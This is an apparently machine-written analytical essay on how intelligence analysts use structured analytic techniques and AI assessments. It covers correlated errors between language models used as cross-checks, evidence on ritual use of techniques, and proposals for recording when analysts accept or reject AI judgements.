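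*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared showing people evidence for each option with giving them a recommendation and an explanation in two experiments. People who saw evidence for each option made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less, but they under-relied on it slightly more.

The system in these experiments used the "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so one can add up weights as easily as marks in ACH. In the earlier example of the army at the border, the field hospitals have a weight of 2.6 in base 2, the continued leave and the untouched blood supplies −1 each, and the troops 0. The total is 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of an attack, the same as Bayes' rule gave.

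A later test was less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) included a group with no AI and a group that saw both recommendations and evidence. Evidence without a recommendation did not significantly improve people's decisions, and they made little use of it. The system showed evidence only on request, so people could ignore it without effort, as a busy analyst might.

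Participants in *From Evidence to Decision* who used the evidence relied on it more than on their own background knowledge. This is sensible for someone who knows little about the subject, but an experienced analyst may know things the system does not, and she would lose that advantage if she considered only the evidence it selected. *GroundWork* (2026), a tool for comparing arguments, gives the analyst a larger role. In its intelligence example, she writes two competing five-year judgements and then evaluates both against a collection of documents. Its developers tested it with worked examples and experts' comments, which does not show whether it makes judgements more accurate.

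### Competing hypotheses at scale

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls for US agencies to modernise their analytic standards. It argues that the analysis of competing hypotheses has become "more achievable" because AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses at scale, which used to take analysts a great deal of time and labour.

A matrix with 8 hypotheses and 200 reports has 1,600 cells, and an analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 13 hours to fill it in. An AI system could do this quickly, redo the matrix whenever a new report arrived, and include hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have time to consider.

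The analyst then has 1,600 machine judgements. Accepting them all would be as much an act of deference as accepting the machine's conclusion, but checking them all would save her no time. If the system misrated 5% of the cells, or 80 of them, mistakes in random directions would largely cancel out, but mistakes that favour one hypothesis would add up, as would double counting of reports that share a source.

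The analyst could do better by checking selectively, because a few items in a large matrix usually matter far more than the rest. The system could list the cells where a wrong rating would change the ranking of the hypotheses, and she could compare those with the original reports. This would automate part of Heuer's sixth step, though it would not reveal a missing report or hypothesis.

The experiments also do not fully support the claim that AI can "test" hypotheses. HypoArena measured how well models proposed explanations, not how often they identified the true one. A system that applies ACH's scoring rule will reproduce the rule's mistakes, however many hypotheses it handles. The article is right that AI makes ACH less laborious, but agencies still need evidence that the results are accurate.

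### Whether a second model is an independent check

An agency might ask a second AI system, from a different company, to check the first one's assessment or matrix. The value of this check depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

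More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a request was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

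effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent ones.

To see the effect on an analyst's confidence, suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
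|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.56 | 73% | 13% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

An analyst who assumes that two systems make errors independently will raise her confidence from 80% to 94% when the second agrees with the first. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, she should raise it only to 85%.

That correlation comes from judging written responses, and the figure for intelligence questions could be quite different. The closest measurement is in Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This overstates how far the models shared mistakes, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If an event has an even chance of happening and then happens, two forecasters who both correctly said 50% have identical "errors" of 50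 points. The models are also old. But they all tended to overestimate how likely events were, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

Adding more models helps little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 numerical estimates, each from a different small model, would be equivalent to only about 1.65 independent estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, though with 15 models some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared mistakes either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often highly confident in the wrong answers they had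 in common.

Agreement between models is much better evidence of a correct answer in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer questions separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 competition mathematics problems, 3% of graduate-level science questions, and 14% of questions from a broad knowledge test, most of which offered ten choices. A mistaken calculation can produce many different numbers, so two models seldom reach the same wrong one by chance. But many of the questions officials ask analysts are yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so two models that both get one wrong will always agree.

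Liu also found that a model was poor at picking the best of its own answers, and that models that worked without seeing one another's answers provided a useful check. A second system should therefore answer the question from the original reports before it sees the first system's assessment.

Disagreement may then be more useful to the analyst than agreement. If the two systems in the table each answer 100 questions, the first gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would contradict it on 16 of those 20. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the second would contradict it on only about 7 of them, and on about 7 of the 80 correct answers as well. Switching to the second system's answer whenever the two differed would gain nothing, because it would spoil as many answers as it corrected. But an analyst who investigated those 14 cases herself would be checking a set in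 which half of the first system's answers are wrong, compared with a fifth of all its answers. She would still miss the other 13 mistakes, on which the systems agree.

A second AI system may make the same mistakes as the first even if a different company built it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family of models shared just as many errors as one from the same family. Checkers helped most when their errors differed most from those of the model they replaced, although this pattern is based on only six combinations.

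In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to look for suitable pairs of models. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' writing has in common. Among 38 models, the excess of shared wrong answers over chance was about half as large in the pairs with the least in common as in the pairs with the most. An agency could measure shared errors directly on past questions whose outcomes it knows. It would also have to vary what the systems read, because the same planted report can mislead two very different models.

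## How agencies use the techniques in practice, and what they propose for AI

An analyst can fill in a matrix, or ask a second AI system for its view, without changing what she writes. Artner and colleagues warn that SATs are unlikely to improve analysis if they become "box-checking exercises". Agencies have published little on how often this happens, and the best evidence comes from one small review of finished reports and a few surveys of analysts.

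### What counts as ritual use

An analyst uses a technique as a ritual when she completes it after forming her judgement, it changes nothing, and the agency keeps it as proof of compliance. An agency could check for all three by comparing the date of the matrix with the date of the first draft, comparing the drafts from before and after the exercise, and finding out whether anyone ever used the file for anything other than showing compliance.

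None of these conditions is enough on its own. A premortem always comes after the judgement, and it is useful if the team then revises its view. Agencies keep records of good work as well as bad. A careful check will often leave a judgement unchanged because it was sound. "Changes nothing" also has to mean more than leaving the headline probability the same, since an analyst might respond to a check by lowering her confidence level or asking for another satellite photograph.

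For this reason, an agency can learn very little from one unchanged judgement, but more from a long series of them. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 assessments, and a good check leads analysts to correct half of the ten wrong ones. Even if they never change a correct one, they should change about five assessments in 100. An agency that found no changes in 20 checks would have learned little, because that would happen 36% of the time with a check this good. With 100 checks, it would happen only about 0.6% of the time. The agency could then conclude that analysts were not seriously applying the check, or that the check was much weaker than it had hoped.

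The nine analysts in the British trial whose conclusions did not match their own ACH matrices may have been doing something similar. But an analyst can have a good reason to overrule a matrix, especially one that uses ACH's scoring rule.

### What RAND found in finished reports

For their RAND review, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts, and read 63 finished intelligence papers. They noted which papers used an SAT and judged all of them against the standards in Directive 203.

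| Papers | Number read | Number with an SAT | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "What if?" analysis, indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

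The National Intelligence Council writes assessments that draw on all the US intelligence agencies. In Team A/Team B analysis, two groups argue for competing hypotheses. Indicators are events that analysts list in advance as signs that a particular outcome is becoming more likely.

Of the 63 papers, 18 (29%) showed signs of an SAT. Ten of those used scenarios, and one used a key assumptions check. None mentioned ACH, the technique that researchers have tested most.

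Some analysts may have used a technique without saying so. Artner and colleagues think this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all included a note on their research methods. They also stress that the sample was too small to represent the agencies' work in general. They picked the CIA assessments partly because the agency was known for emphasising SATs and because analysts seemed more likely to use them in longer papers, so if anything the sample probably overstates how common the techniques were in 2014.

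Papers with and without SATs generally met the quality standards, though with mixed results. Those with SATs were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements and at arguing logically, and clearly better at considering alternatives. Papers without SATs tended to predict a single outcome, usually that current trends would continue.

Some of that advantage follows from the format, since a paper built around three scenarios contains alternatives even if its authors never took the second and third seriously. The reviewers also knew which papers used SATs, and analysts may have used them mainly on questions that already invited several answers. The review is also slightly inconsistent. Artner and colleagues write that they saw no alternative hypotheses in the papers without SATs, but describe some National Intelligence Council papers without SATs that briefly discussed alternative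 outcomes.

The reviewers did not check whether any of the judgements proved accurate, so the review does not show that SATs make analysts right more often. It does support the claim that written analysis using SATs tends to cover a wider range of possibilities, which is useful to a reader who has to plan for more than one future.

It is hard to tell from a finished report whether a technique was used as a ritual. In the CIA paper that relied on an assumptions check, analysts named four assumptions behind a widely shared view. They set out the evidence for and against each one, considered what would follow if it were wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix recorded how confident they were in each assumption and who disagreed. Many of the National Intelligence Council's papers listed key assumptions in an opening section and offered no alternative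 hypotheses. The Council's practice looks more like a ritual, but the CIA analysts might have made up their minds before they began, and the Council's analysts might have dropped several bad assumptions before publication.

The Team A/Team B paper did not say whether the two teams really disagreed or were only role-playing. Nemeth's experiments suggest that this affects how much the exercise helps.

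Artner and colleagues' most important finding may be that the agencies had made "little effort" to find out whether SATs work. The agencies and ODNI regularly graded samples of finished reports, but the graders did not assess whether analysts had used SATs, what difference the techniques made, or whether the reports were accurate. Heuer had said in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or the money to test the techniques systematically. Artner and colleagues proposed larger reviews, a survey of analysts across the agencies, and controlled experiments with groups of analysts. The agencies did not fund further work on the study.

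### Why analysts use the techniques or avoid them

People in almost all of RAND's interviews said many analysts find SATs too slow, especially for reports with short deadlines. Supporters answered that using a technique early can save time later in editing the report and getting colleagues to agree to it. Some regional offices used SATs widely on hard questions for senior readers, reportedly with good results.

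*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that surveyed 80 analysts at a US agency, however, found no statistically significant link between time pressure and the use of SATs (p = 0.74). One in three of the analysts said they never used the techniques. Those with more training in analysis were more likely to use them (0.41 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and so, to a lesser degree, were those who thought them valuable (0.23).

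The interviews and the survey can both be right. If nearly everyone in an agency is short of time, time pressure will not explain why some analysts use SATs and others don't. Analysts who say "I have no time" may also mean "I don't think this is worth my time", which would fit the link with perceived value. A sample of 80 people from a single agency is also too small to rule out a modest effect of time pressure. Training may encourage analysts to use the techniques, or analysts who like the techniques may take more courses.

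Coulthart surveyed analysts at an American fusion centre, where several agencies pool information, and sums up the result as "most analysts think SATs are useful...just not for them". The survey was small, but this attitude would help explain how using the techniques becomes a ritual. An analyst who approves of a technique in general but sees no use for it in her own work has good reason to fill in the form quickly if her manager demands one. Gustafson calls structured analysis "a professional obligation" for the military. Such an obligation will lead analysts to complete more forms, but it won't necessarily make them change their minds more often.

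Some researchers doubt that analysts need so much correction. Mandeep Dhami and Kathryn Careless asked 113 British analysts how often they would use particular strategies in typical tasks. The analysts didn't know that trainers and managers had already labelled each strategy "deliberative" or "intuitive". Dhami and colleagues write in a 2024 paper that the analysts reported using deliberative strategies more often than intuitive ones when they established what a customer wanted, processed data and communicated conclusions. They reported using both equally often when they planned their work, obtained data and interpreted the results. Experience, skill and training made little difference.

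The survey is weak evidence for Dhami and colleagues' inference that analysts may not typically suffer from the biases that intuitive thinking causes. The analysts reported no preference for deliberation at the interpretation stage, when they decide what the evidence means and so would accept or challenge an AI assessment. Hiding the labels made it harder to give the approved answer, but many people can still guess that careful comparison sounds better than a hunch.

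Self-reports also can't reveal what analysts don't notice about their own reasoning, however the questionnaire is designed. An analyst who anchors on a figure is usually unaware of it, and the mechanics who valued the dented Opel would probably have said they had inspected the car thoroughly. An analyst who filled in a matrix after deciding can't be expected to report this if she sincerely believes the matrix helped her decide.

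Dhami and Careless (2021) point out in *Intelligence Analysis Support Guide* that earlier research found analysts do not routinely follow a logical sequence of steps. An assumptions check is meant to come at the start of a project, but an analyst who moves back and forth between reading, writing and checking may not have a clear start. A late date on the form would then be weak evidence of ritual use, so an agency would have to look at how the analyst's judgement changed over several drafts to detect it.

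### How agencies use AI in 2026

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has said the agency expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, he described systems that would help analysts draft reports, find patterns in very large datasets, test conclusions and notice threats. Analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what the systems produce. They still have to decide how much confidence to attach to a machine's findings and how to tell readers which parts are human judgement.

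The agency has gone further at least once. UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) reports that Ellis mentioned more than 300 AI projects in 2025 in a speech on 9 April, and said that one of them led to an intelligence product created entirely by a machine. The blog adds that no human analyst directed its production. If that is correct, there was no analyst to use SATs, which are designed for the person doing the analysis, and the first person who could challenge the assessment was a reviewer or a reader.

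The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, is pressing the agency to move quickly on AI. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," he said, as quoted in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also changing how they work to adopt AI rapidly. These accounts describe ambitions and numbers of projects, but they don't report how often analysts accept, change or reject an AI assessment, so they cannot show whether analysts defer too much.

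### What insiders propose

People inside the agencies have many ideas about how analysts should work with AI. These ideas are professional opinion rather than evidence, although some agree with the experiments.

One group of proposals would tighten the rules for American analysts. Analysts would mark which parts of a report came from AI and describe the prompts that produced them. Agencies would enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and SATs. Analysts would consult several AI models as well as colleagues, so that they did not all converge on the same answer. They would also learn about typical AI failures, such as invented facts and overconfidence. Agencies would keep audit logs, add validation steps, and review cases where an AI-derived judgement proved wrong.

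The argument for such rules is that AI can influence an analyst long before she reaches a conclusion, by shaping how she frames the question and which explanations she considers. A busy analyst may then accept the AI's text uncritically. A junior analyst who asks AI instead of a mentor may never learn to judge evidence well.

The experiments support some of these proposals better than others. Teaching analysts where a particular system tends to fail seems promising. Using several models will help less than it appears to, because the models share many of their errors. The case for enforcing structured analytic techniques is weak when the technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which has not made people more accurate in trials.

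The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence has published three articles by analysts who see the problem differently. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward quick, easily read work and gradually make it harder to sustain deep understanding or hold back from a conclusion. This effect is unintended and rarely causes an immediate error. Edmondson wants analysts to make their "posture choice" explicit, which presumably means deciding openly whether a question calls for a fast answer or for patience.

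Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that generative AI increases the pressure for radical change in how agencies work, and warns that without such change they could become obsolete before they notice. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes a change of this kind, in which collection, analysis and distribution would happen at the same time and people and machines would exchange information continuously.

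Edmondson and Schlickenmaier agree that technology is changing analysis itself, not only its tools, but they fear opposite mistakes. Their disagreement matters for SATs because, if reports are updated all the time, there may be no finished judgement for a devil's advocate to attack. An agency that adopts this faster process would have to decide when to stop and check. For instance, it could do so whenever an estimate moves by more than 20 percentage points.

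The third article, *AI and Expertise*, makes deference look more normal. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, sees intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot attend another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them.

If Martin is right, an analyst who relies on an AI system is doing what her own readers do every day. But she can often open the reports that the AI read, whereas a president could not have sat in on the foreign meeting. Her time is limited, but she can use some of it to check the assessments where a mistake would do the most harm.

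### British guidance

British guidance endorses structure less strongly. For *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), staff at Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, interviewed and observed analysts as they used old systems and new AI ones. Some analysts said working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

Dstl praises Heuer's work but thinks he created a false opposition by ranking careful reasoning above intuition, because an experienced analyst in a fast-moving crisis may have little except intuition to go on. It also warns that an emphasis on bias can replace healthy scepticism with overwhelming self-doubt. An analyst in that state might abandon a correct hunch because a confident AI assessment contradicted it. Dstl adds that it is probably easier to build AI that supports structured methods than AI that supports intuition.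 Agencies may therefore end up with automated SATs whether or not those are what analysts need.

The guidance is more useful on how analysts learn which sources to trust. An analyst usually compares a system's answer with answers from elsewhere, and so learns about the system as well as the world. If she can't see how it reached its answer, she will trust it less and work more slowly. AI can shorten a decision from weeks to minutes, but analysts spend some of the time saved working out why the system answered as it did. If an agency counts all of that time as savings, its analysts will have no time to check the answers.

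Dstl found it hard to measure whether AI helps because analysts rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and few are free to take part in controlled tests. Dstl recommends trying systems in real work, with users helping to define success, and regards users' opinions as relevant even when they misjudge their own performance. Asking users is a reasonable way to find out whether a tool is annoying, but Buçinca's experiment showed that it is a poor way to measure over-reliance.

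Other British guidance concerns what readers of an assessment should be told. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the British government's senior decision-makers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. CETaS spent seven months on research in British agencies and departments. The report uses "AI-enriched intelligence" to mean any insight that comes partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. The UK government says the report found that AI could worsen the uncertainty inherent in intelligence.

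techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, lists the recommendations. The official who sets standards for British intelligence assessment should write guidance on how to express uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, with standard terms for the limitations of AI. The guidance should also say how much AI involvement an assessment needs before its readers have to be told. Participants in the research repeatedly said that decision-makers would need a basic understanding of AI before they could base important decisions on such material.

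### Which proposals would reveal a ritual

An agency that wants to know whether analysts challenge AI assessments needs records of them doing so. The best records would show that an analyst changed or rejected an assessment, and why. The table compares the main proposals on this point and three ideas about record-keeping.

| Proposal | What the agency would have on file | Would it show a change or rejection, with a reason? |
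|---|---|---|
| Enforce SATs and dissent | A completed matrix or a dissenting memo | Not unless it also keeps the earlier draft |
| Label AI contributions | The AI's share of the final text, and the prompts | No, because rejected material disappears |
| Consult several models | Several answers | No |
| Train analysts | Attendance lists | No |
| Keep audit logs | What the system produced, and perhaps each edit | The change, but not the reason |
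| Tell readers about AI use (CETaS) | A caveat in the report | No |
| Record sources for audit (UK government) | A list of evaluated sources | Only if it lists the AI assessment and why the analyst discounted it |
| Log the hypotheses considered (The Cipher Brief) | Each hypothesis and each step | Yes, if the analyst writes the reasons |
| Have someone take notes (National Intelligence Academy) | How the team weighed each idea | Yes, if the AI's answer is one of the ideas |

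Only some of the last three ideas were designed with AI in mind. The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, updated in January 2025, expects analysts to record their sources clearly enough for an audit. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that final reports usually leave out the alternatives the analyst considered, and suggests that AI tools could preserve every step in a searchable log. The director of Australia's National Intelligence Academy recommends that a scribe sit in on discussions and record how the group weighed each idea and whether the group kept it.

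Labels can also miss an AI's influence on an analyst's estimate. If an analyst reads an AI assessment of 70% and then writes her own paragraph with an estimate of 65%, the label would credit the paragraph to a human, although the figure might come almost entirely from the AI.

A useful record could be short. For the missile test, it might read: "My estimate before reading the assessment: 20%. AI assessment: 70%. Final estimate: 30%. Three of the assessment's five sources repeat the same informant." A reviewer could check the claim about the informant in a few minutes, and could later compare all three figures with what happened. Filling in a matrix of 200 reports would take far longer, and the reviewer would learn less from it about how the analyst treated the AI's answer.

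Analysts might come to fill in even this record by rote, using a stock phrase such as "sourcing concerns" or asking the AI system to write the reason for them. The Cipher Brief's proposal is particularly vulnerable to this. A system that records every step of an analyst's reasoning can also invent the steps, so a full file would no longer show that someone had spent time on it.

The rules for the record could also push analysts towards deference. If an analyst has to justify rejecting an AI assessment but can accept one with a click, accepting is less work and carries less risk. An agency could avoid this by asking for a sentence of explanation either way, at least for important judgements. It would also need to decide what the records are for, because analysts who expect an inspector to read their reasons will write them to satisfy the inspector. When Dstl recommends questionnaires about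 workload, it tells managers to assure analysts that nobody is reviewing their performance, and to keep that promise.

Reviews of past mistakes have a similar problem. An agency that investigates only the AI-derived judgements that proved wrong will find over-reliance but never under-reliance, because when an analyst rejects a correct AI warning, the judgement that fails is her own. Edmondson's concern that hurried work rarely causes immediate errors is another reason not to wait for failures. An agency would learn more by reviewing a random sample of cases, including those in which the analyst overruled the AI and those in which nothing went wrong.
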